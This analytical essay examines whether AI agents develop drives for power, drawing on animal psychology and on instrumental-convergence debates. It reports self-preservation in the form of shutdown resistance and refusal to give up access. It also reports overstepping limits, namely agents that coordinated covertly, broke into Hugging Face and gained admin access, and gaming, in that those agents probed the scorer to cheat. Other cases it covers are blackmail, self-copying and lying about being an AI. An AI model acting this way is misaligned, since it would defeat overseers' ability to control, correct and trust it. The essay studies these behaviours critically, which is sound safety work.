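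Some of the results suggest imitation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's expectations of humans and 0.39 with their expectations of AI. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. The study provides little evidence about habit or pull, because it didn't train the models to associate a cue or an action with a reward.

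### The lesson of Nim

Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s thought they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that a "sentence" of 16 signs was just a repeated request for an orange.

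Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers do not share. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied about being an AI. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

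Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs as well as striking examples of it, and to say beforehand what would count as scheming. They also want comparisons that test more mundane explanations. In some shutdown tests, for example, a model has instructions both to finish its work and to let itself be switched off. They suggest giving it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the wavering isn't specific to shutdown. A similar test for the cloud credits would use a notice about unclaimed conference badges. An agent that claims the badges just as readily probably isn't seeking computing power.

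A researcher involved in several of the criticised studies agreed that claims about how often a model would misbehave need controls, but argued that other claims need less. One clear case can show that a model is capable of an elaborate deception, provided nothing simpler could have produced it. One violation is also enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, which is what a stress test tries to do. This is a good defence of those studies as stress tests. But the claim borrowed from animal psychology is about what models tend to do, and both sides agree that such claims need controls.

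They disagree more about language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, and we learn little about an actor's own desires from watching him play a gangster. The researcher replied that this is a reason to talk about beliefs and desires, as long as we attribute them to the character. The default assistant character's desires matter a lot because people usually deal with that character.

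Gupta and colleagues show why controls matter even when the behaviour is real. One study reported that models sabotaged their own shutdown, but a follow-up traced much of this to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. In a different kind of experiment, Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers and found that the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the scoring model and the threshold.

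Animal research also shows that caution can go too far. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* points out that fear of anthropomorphism led psychologists to overlook complex thinking in apes, crows and octopuses. The neurobiologist Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation. An explanation by imitation avoids this trap only if it makes falsifiable predictions. In the credits test, the imitation explanation fails if changing the character makes no difference.

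*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the UK AI Security Institute, comes much closer to the standards that Summerfield and colleagues set. The researchers registered their plans in advance and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied six features that affect whether misbehaviour makes strategic sense, such as a threat to replace the AI, and six that don't, such as the date. The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well.

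One of the strategic features was whether the misbehaviour would achieve its aim. This resembles devaluation, because a planner should be less likely to take an action that no longer works, just as it should be less likely to take one whose result is worthless. Yet this feature was not among those with the largest effects, which included instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, and instructions discouraging misbehaviour. This is some evidence against planning as the main explanation in these scenarios, although models may sometimes have missed the relevant detail. None of the 12 features made the result worthless while leaving the action effective, as the credits test would.

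## Arguments that trained models will acquire animal-like drives for power

An agent that claims 5,000 computing credits it doesn't need has wasted a few steps and perhaps some money. People who worry about power-seeking fear that such acts come from a lasting drive and that their results accumulate. To reach that conclusion from what we know about training takes five premises:

1. Training rewards acquiring resources or access in some situations.
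2. What training rewards as a means, the model comes to seek as an end, as people do with money.
3. The tendency also appears in situations unlike those in training.
4. It persists or even grows when the agent has instructions to the contrary and already has enough.
5. The gains from separate episodes add up to growing power.

The first three could hold for a model that doesn't resemble an animal. Persistence and accumulation depend much more on the comparison with animals, because an animal's bodily needs sustain its tendencies and its gains stay with a single body.

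### What training rewards

Training records can show whether training rewards a model for acquiring resources or permissions, and studies of rats have no bearing on that question. Software tasks often require an agent to install a package, ask for a permission or use more memory. Suppose a model requests a larger machine in half of its attempts at a task, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. In group relative policy optimization, the attempts with a request then have an average advantage of about +0.10 and the others about −0.10, so training makes requests more common. If the larger machine makes no difference to success, both averages are zero and training does not systematically favour requests.

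The premise is therefore true of some tasks, and how much it matters depends on how many there are. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines training checkpoints of the model OLMo-3, treats instrumental convergence as a thesis that holds only under certain conditions, for similar reasons. Some intermediate states, such as having resources or avoiding interruption, make success easier. But agents with different goals may also need different means, so researchers have to measure what a given training run produces.

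### From useful to wanted

Support for the second premise comes mostly from animals and people, but the following two examples are weaker than they look. Rats nibble a lever that has come before sugar, but a lever that had come before salt became attractive when the rats' bodies needed salt, so its appeal still depended on what it led to. People go on saving money long after they have enough for anything they plan to buy, but most stop wanting a banknote once shops stop accepting it.

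Without the comparison to animals, the argument is that training reinforces attempts that score well, regardless of the motive behind them. If a model obtains a password in one attempt because the task requires it, and in another because it has a general liking for passwords, both attempts get the same reinforcement. Training could therefore produce a general desire for access, though this doesn't make that outcome likely.

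In a 2024 Alignment Forum post, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) argued that training could produce what he called intrinsic power-seeking. He reasoned that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. He saw "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits would come to prioritise power for the AI's own sake. In a mild case, an agent reserves slightly more computing time than it needs on every job. In a severe case, it copies itself to another server as a precaution.

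Turner compared this to sycophancy. Rewarding answers that people approve of may have taught chatbots to flatter, and rewarding access may similarly teach agents to seek it. The comparison has the advantage of being about models, but flattery can win approval in almost any conversation, while extra access helps with only some tasks.

He also predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations, in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan.

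The writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental reasoning. Both predictions already seemed true to him, and he would expect them of any flexible agent that must handle a huge range of tasks. Buying a little extra computing time is like buying insurance, which usually turns out to be unnecessary but sometimes pays off. An agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Muscles "intrinsically desire" to fire when told to, he wrote, but nobody concludes that a person's movements serve no further purpose.

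Gwern is right that Turner's predictions don't distinguish between the two accounts, but changing the price of a resource should. Suppose a job has a 2% chance of needing a second server, and failing for lack of one would cost $500. Reserving the server is then worth up to $10. An agent that reserves it as insurance should do so at $5 but not at $50, while an agent that simply likes having servers may reserve it at both prices.

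This test is harder to interpret if the agent follows a rule of thumb. An agent that learned in training that spare servers usually help may reserve one at $50 without checking whether it is worth the price. If someone points out the price, that agent should drop the idea, while an agent that wants servers for their own sake should be more reluctant to do so. The distinction also matters for prevention, because better information can correct a bad estimate of a server's worth but not a desire to own one.

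### Beyond the training situations

Animals carry tendencies into new situations, like the rats that pressed harder when they heard the sound paired with sugar. Models do too, as their changes of persona show. But only tests on models can show how often a model will acquire things it doesn't need.

*SysAdmin* tested seven models on administration tasks that they could complete with ordinary permissions. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, so an agent could carry over what it had gathered. A language-model judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of them. After correction, the rates of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents rarely acquired unnecessary resources, with an average rate of 0.87% before correction.

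Those are low rates for a test in which taking more was often useful and always possible. The judge could detect the behaviour, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges. But the researchers had tuned it to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, so the rates may leave out mild cases.

A threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. In some runs, the prompt said that the agent would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with this threat alone and 14 of 700 with no added pressure. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the threat may have had no effect. Claude Opus 4.6 often reacted by going back to repair earlier tasks and raise its pass rate, and it said so openly.

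Task difficulty had a larger effect. Agents that took 16 to 20 turns on a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished within five. This would make sense if agents sought extra access when the permitted method wasn't working. But the pattern was clear within only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and part of Gemini's score came from confusion, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions.

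### Instructions and having enough

The claim that a tendency to seek power will persist rests on an analogy with hunger, which returns after every meal regardless of instructions. The claim that it will intensify rests on an analogy with sensitization, in which repeated exposure strengthens a response. An agent with fixed weights has no counterpart to either process, so these claims need direct evidence that models defy instructions or keep acquiring more after they have enough.

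The best-known evidence comes from a shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

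Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 follow-up, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setup. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a participant's small replication with o4-mini. The table gives the share of runs in which each model failed to comply.

| Model | No instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority | Source |
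|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – | Thorstad |
| o3 | 88–95% | 2% | 0% | Thorstad; last figure Google DeepMind |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% | Thorstad |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% | Google DeepMind |
| o4-mini | – | 15% | 0% | BlueDot |

Google DeepMind used a stricter standard for its Gemini figures than Palisade did. It counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem, even looking at the shutdown file, whereas Palisade counted only runs in which the model bypassed the shutdown.

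Google DeepMind's researchers read Gemini's reasoning and found that when it failed to comply after the warning, it was trying to finish the maths or save its progress. They concluded that the model had two conflicting orders and no clear instruction about which took priority. They then told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, while keeping the instruction that shutdown took priority. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, but a survival drive anything like hunger should have been visible.

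A reader of the post objected that the researchers had explained too much away. In the reader's view, the model had inferred that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, which is the reasoning that people worried about power-seeking expect. A clear instruction overrode that reasoning this time, but nobody can forbid every harmful means in advance. One of the researchers answered that the model was protecting a particular task in a particular situation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general wish to survive.

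The two explanations are compatible. The instructions did not make clear how much finishing the maths mattered, and the model then reasoned that avoiding shutdown would let it finish. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a tendency to complete tasks. The results are evidence against a drive strong enough to defy a clear order, at least for these models on this task.

Even so, making the shutdown instruction clear enough took some work, and few users will test a prompt a thousand times before giving it to an agent. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after Palisade specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Palisade's prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried them in its own setup.

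An agent may also disobey because it doubts where an order came from. In *SysAdmin*, agents received a security alert with a code from the original prompt and an order to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for better proof. Developers want agents to be suspicious of impostors, so this resistance may be a side effect of a safety measure.

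The highest recent rates of resistance come from the SurvAIval scenarios, where Zhang and colleagues found that agents asked to give up access or computing resources resisted in 69% of episodes. All 15 models resisted at least sometimes, and for 13 of them no other kind of decision had a higher rate. Decisions about accepting shutdown ranked somewhere in the middle. This is the best evidence so far that models are especially reluctant to lose access.

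Several things may have inflated the rate. The scenarios combined all the pressures the researchers had identified, including severe consequences for the agent, work likely to fail without it, and nobody checking. Resistance also included protesting briefly before complying and handing the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases counted as resistance. The agents were also keeping something they already had, which is different from seeking more.

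In a separate set of 12 scenarios, resistance blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when agents faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when they faced a restricted mode instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior barely changed, whichever pressure the researchers lowered. It comes closest to showing a tendency that doesn't depend on circumstances, although a fixed habit would produce the same results as a drive. The results don't seem to be explained by agents believing the threat was unreal either, since telling them that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%.

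There is less evidence about whether agents stop acquiring a resource once they have enough. None of these experiments tested this by giving an agent increasing amounts of a resource. SysAdmin comes closest, because its agents already had what they needed and seldom took more. Without the animal evidence, the remaining premise is roughly that some models keep access when their instructions leave room for it, and some still do so when most people would consider the instructions clear. That gives no reason to expect the tendency to grow with use.

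### Gains that add up

An animal that finds food can use the energy to look for more. The idea that separate gains add up to growing power is based on an individual like this, which lives on to keep and use what it gains. A model instance usually ends with its run, so its gains have to persist somewhere else to add up across runs, such as in an account, a notes file or updated weights.

Survival alone produces slow growth, such as the 20 or so unneeded permissions that a shared account gained over 1,000 runs. Growth speeds up only if later instances find the permissions and use them to get more. Suppose each permission raises the chance of adding another by a tenth of its original level, from 2% to 2.2%, then 2.4% and so on. The expected total after 1,000 runs is about 64, and after 1,500 runs it is about 190, compared with 30 without this effect. (At 490 permissions the chance would reach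 100%, and the growth could speed up no further.)

This can happen without any single instance lasting, but the runs have to be connected. If each run starts with a clean account and no notes, 1,500 acquisitive instances are no more powerful than one. Without the analogy to animals, the argument therefore depends on whether the runs share storage, which the people who run the agents can check.

### The Hugging Face break-in

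In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

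*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

This incident appears to fit the argument borrowed from animals. The agents sought access far beyond their task, in a place they had no permission to enter. Their separate efforts added up because the message board preserved progress across agents, much as an animal's continuing body lets it build on what it has already gained. Early in the incident, an agent with a limited budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Together, the agents reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think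 even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

Unclear instructions don't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The prompt limited them to one specified weakness in their own target, and many acknowledged in the transcripts that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and the investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

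The motive is harder to establish. The Decoder had reported OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Of the 100 agents the investigators looked at, all of which joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the software that would score their work, or information about it. 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. These numbers come from AI analysts reading the agents' reasoning, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

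The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be beaten in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out answers that would pass. But the paper describing the test had led them to believe that the scorer would check how they got their answers, so they tried to find out how to fool it. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

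A plan to get a passing score is the explanation that best fits these facts. It explains why the agents focused on the scorer, and why a false belief about marking could lead hundreds of them to target a company unrelated to their tasks. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the incident, similarly suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it.

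Planning to raise their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended or endangered their own runs to gather information for others. Several of these believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, but one still had a very large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. Other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. The agents might also have been imitating a loyal team member. Fortune (2026) reports that when models protected one another from shutdown, researchers raised the possibility of "AI solidarity". A craving for access for its own benefit would not lead an agent to help others in these ways.

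The best evidence for such a craving comes from the 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. A learned pull towards access could explain this, but so could a reasonable search for useful information that might be anywhere. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so training may have rewarded some of this behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and according to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace the motives in such incidents back to training.

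The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work appeared to lose interest after others found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the targets in the test. The investigators think the lack of useful results about the scorer also contributed to the decline in activity. If the agents had craved access, we would expect the attack to have continued for as long as there was more to take. But the evidence about why they stopped is limited. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside ended their runs, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest. By July 13 some had turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to one of them, which is consistent with either a craving for access or a continuing effort to tamper with the test.

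The craving theory would also suggest the wrong precautions, such as hiding valuable systems from agents, or perhaps giving agents generous access from the start to satisfy them. More access of the ordinary kind would not have made the impossible tasks possible. Dropping those tasks, or giving credit for reporting that they were impossible, would have removed many agents' reason to cheat. Even telling the agents how OpenAI would mark their work would probably have prevented most of the attack, although many would then have handed in their illegitimate answers and passed. Keeping the agents from communicating would have helped whatever their motive, because the attack depended on what they learned from one another.

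## Arguments that models without bodies will not seek power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably did not crave access, and some writers doubt that any language model could. These writers argue that animals seek survival and dominance because evolution gave them drives to do so. They conclude that language models will not seek power, because the models did not evolve and have no bodies to keep alive.

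### Intelligence without appetite

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that in people, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book, Pinker adds that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cook themselves for people to eat.

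The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI systems had no need of a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They added that even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a desire for dominance. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance.

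The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026). HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it and pleads for its life when the survivor pulls out its memory. Boudry argues that this seems natural to us because, until recently, every goal-directed agent we knew had evolved, and evolved creatures put staying alive before almost everything else. A chess program's "goal" of winning, by contrast, covers a single game. Boudry says in the Human Progress version of the essay that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate.

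The essay builds on an earlier reply to the AI-risk researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish because they meet its usual conditions: they vary, some spread more than others, and their successors inherit their features. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that dogs meet these conditions too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. AI is closer to a domesticated species than to a wild one because developers decide which systems to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. The danger would come if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human control.

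This is a good but limited answer to Hendrycks. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They also consider an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so natural selection would not have made it selfish. That is fair, but training might have done so in some other way, and breeders can only select against traits they notice.

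In another version of the argument, from Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that an AI would care about surviving only if it were organised like a real body, in which every part can fail and depends on the other parts and on the outside world. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. By contrast, Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and so might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow.

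### Other causes

Models did not evolve, so they lack one cause of power-seeking, but they may have others. The absence of evolution makes power-seeking less likely than it would be if models had evolved. It is also a reply to people who infer a will to survive from intelligence alone. But to conclude that models will not seek power, one must also assume that nothing else would make them do so.

A writer for the Human Progress newsletter told a reader that an AI system has no such motives "unless we deliberately build or evolve" them into it. But training can also produce tendencies by accident. Cursor's coding model, for example, learned to write invalid commands. Training could strengthen a tendency to acquire resources in much the same way.

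A model might also seek power without having learned to like it, either because power would help with a plan or because the model is imitating someone who seeks power.

### Power as a means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI with goals would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep others from changing its goals. These "drives" are conclusions a planner would reach about what helps it succeed, and unlike hunger, they don't come from a bodily deficit. The idea that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful is called instrumental convergence.

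Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds half the time. An agent with one machine can make one attempt, but with three machines it can make three independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The calculation is the same whether the task is forecasting the weather, designing a drug or making paperclips, so a planner with any of these goals has a reason to want more machines. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch off the agent with three machines before it starts, its chance of success drops to 70%, so it also has a reason to prevent that.

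Drawbacks can outweigh these reasons. If taking the machines meant a 60% chance that overseers would catch the agent and shut it down first, it would succeed only 35% of the time and would do better with the one machine it had.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the instrumental convergence thesis as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In a 2019 online exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a simulated robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

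LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Russell pointed out that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had maximised clicks for years before it changed its objective. In replying as he did, LeCun concedes that a planner without safeguards could be dangerous, so the dispute is about whether developers will get the safeguards right, regardless of whether the planner has a body or evolved.

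Boudry proposes that AI systems should have only conditional, time-limited goals, such as doing a task while they are running and subject to further instructions. An explicit rule could set their reward to zero if they resist shutdown. Those would be good goals to aim for, but developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They reward observable behaviour, and the model may learn a different goal from the one they intended. In the shutdown experiments, some models kept working even after an instruction to allow shutdown. A chess engine is a poor guide here because it searches only moves on the board, while the options for an agent that can run commands include disabling a shutdown script.

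Boudry also objects, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in Quanta Magazine. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't gather all the world's resources to make sure that nobody stops them. They have many other goals, and doing so would be far too much trouble for a coffee.

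### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this kind of objection by separating three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals, and the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad uses himself as an example of why these claims differ. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

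The third claim therefore requires agents that care very little about what happens to people. Thorstad thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong don't show anything close to such indifference. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests, but it was a very simple system. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

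An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a difficult task. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently understood the rule they were breaking. But the break-in was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't establish the third claim.

Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the default. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021, before shard theory. They define the power of a situation s as

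Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ discounts later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front converts total reward into reward per step.

Suppose that shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while staying on lets it choose one of three other states and remain there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. We can also count the ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 assignments and shutdown in six. The theorem extends this counting to more complicated situations, where, roughly, the branch with more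 options is best for at least as many possible reward functions as the other branch.

Thorstad replies with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose the agent, instead of shutting down, can enter a network of 20 states where it harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If the 23 final states have different rewards in random order, the best one is in Dreamland 87% of the time. Most agents would then choose to count sheep, and developers would have an easy solution. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would choose shutdown either.

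Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about what training will produce by shuffling an agent's rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding murder and blackmail as options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

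His remaining objection is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in that sense without needing to take control of anything away from anyone.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against an earlier version of this critique. Suppose we know only that an agent has goals. The agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every prospect the second does and more. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and get the same result as if it had shut down.

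However, most real choices open some options and close others, and then the prediction can fail. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each of which can lead to any of the same four outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is a half instead of a third. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

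Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would help achieve almost any goal. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give something up for what they gain.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, said the 2019 debate had missed the main question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. For language models, what they learn matters more than which policy is best, and Thorstad is right that counting possible goals doesn't tell us what training will produce. But the Dreamland example does not defeat the simpler argument from planning. If an agent has to file a report on Friday, we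 can tell from its goal that counting sheep won't help, without knowing how many states that would lead to.

### What an agent would need

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI would have to meet to seek power as part of a plan. None of them involves evolution or a body.

The first group of conditions concerns agency. The AI must make plans that control what it does, follow them consistently enough to carry them out, and consider gaining power as one of its options. The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care about some result in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to hack into extra machines, however useful they would be.

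The AI also needs sufficient incentive, which means seeking power has to look better overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million but would have to lie, break the law and go into hiding. Suppose keeping the job is worth 10, the money is worth 100, lying and hiding reduce that by 30, and failure is worth −60. With even odds of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than the job, so the employee stays honest. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the theft is worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 60 = 57, so the employee would steal the money even though their values haven't changed.

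Carlsmith thinks that existing agents meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, and that companies are working towards the rest. An assistant that can carry out a week-long project has to plan and pursue results. He sees less commercial need for agents that plan over unlimited periods, but such an agent could emerge by accident, for example if a model took "harmlessness" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

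He is less sure about incentives. An AI that could take over the world easily would have little to fear from failure and could choose a route that respected most of its scruples, so even a small benefit might be enough to motivate it. Tarsney also finds instrumental convergence most informative in this case. When success is far from certain, developers can make power harder to get and train agents to dislike the steps it would take. Societies reduce theft similarly, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

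### Ambition learned from text

Language models did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of people who did. That writing is full of characters who lie when threatened or scheme to get ahead, and a model can learn these patterns without having a survival instinct.

Boudry uses imitation to explain why Claude resorted to blackmail in the test where a company planned to replace it. In the Human Progress version of the essay, he notes that the prompt was full of hints at blackmail and showed colleagues lamenting the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. A model good at continuing stories would continue this one with a desperate act. Quanta Magazine makes a similar point about an experiment by Apollo Research, in which a chatbot tried to copy itself to another server. The researchers had told it to pursue its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered.

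This is a good reason not to see a survival instinct in these experiments, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. The essay in Quanta Magazine concludes that we needn't fear an AI with a will to live unless we tell it to have one. That exception is large because people who badly want a job done do tell others to do whatever it takes. A situation can also resemble a thriller without anyone intending it. Mitchell has doubts about instrumental convergence, but she says a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only role-playing. Boudry likewise advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

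Power-seeking that comes from imitation has limits that planned power-seeking lacks. It can end when the character or setting changes, and a plan borrowed from a thriller may work badly outside fiction. If imitation were the only cause, developers could prevent much of the danger by training a decent character, as the persona selection model suggests, and by testing which situations bring out a different one.

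### Long tasks and the loss of a restraint

One argument, which appeared online in 2026, is that text prediction restrains power-seeking. The documents used in pre-training already exist, so the model's prediction can't change what comes next, and training never rewards the model for making later predictions easier. The model therefore has no incentive to gather computing power to predict better, although it may portray a character who gathers computing power.

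Reinforcement learning removes this restraint, because the model's actions change what happens next and the final score affects how training adjusts the probability of each action. If logging in to a server at step 3 helped an agent succeed at step 300, training makes the login more likely.

Acquiring resources is also more worthwhile on longer tasks. Suppose an agent can spend an hour getting access to a machine that doubles its speed. If it has 90 minutes for a task, this leaves half an hour at double speed, which equals only an hour of ordinary work, so it would do better to start the task at once. If it has ten hours, this leaves nine hours at double speed, which equals 18 hours of ordinary work. Getting access first is better whenever the agent has more than two hours.

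On this argument, models will increasingly choose actions for their consequences as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning and set longer tasks that require more general problem-solving. The change may be gradual, because pre-training comes first and seems to shape a model more strongly, and because a decent character barely lowers a model's score on a maths problem. But agents that pursue results are useful, so competition gives developers a reason to continue this training.

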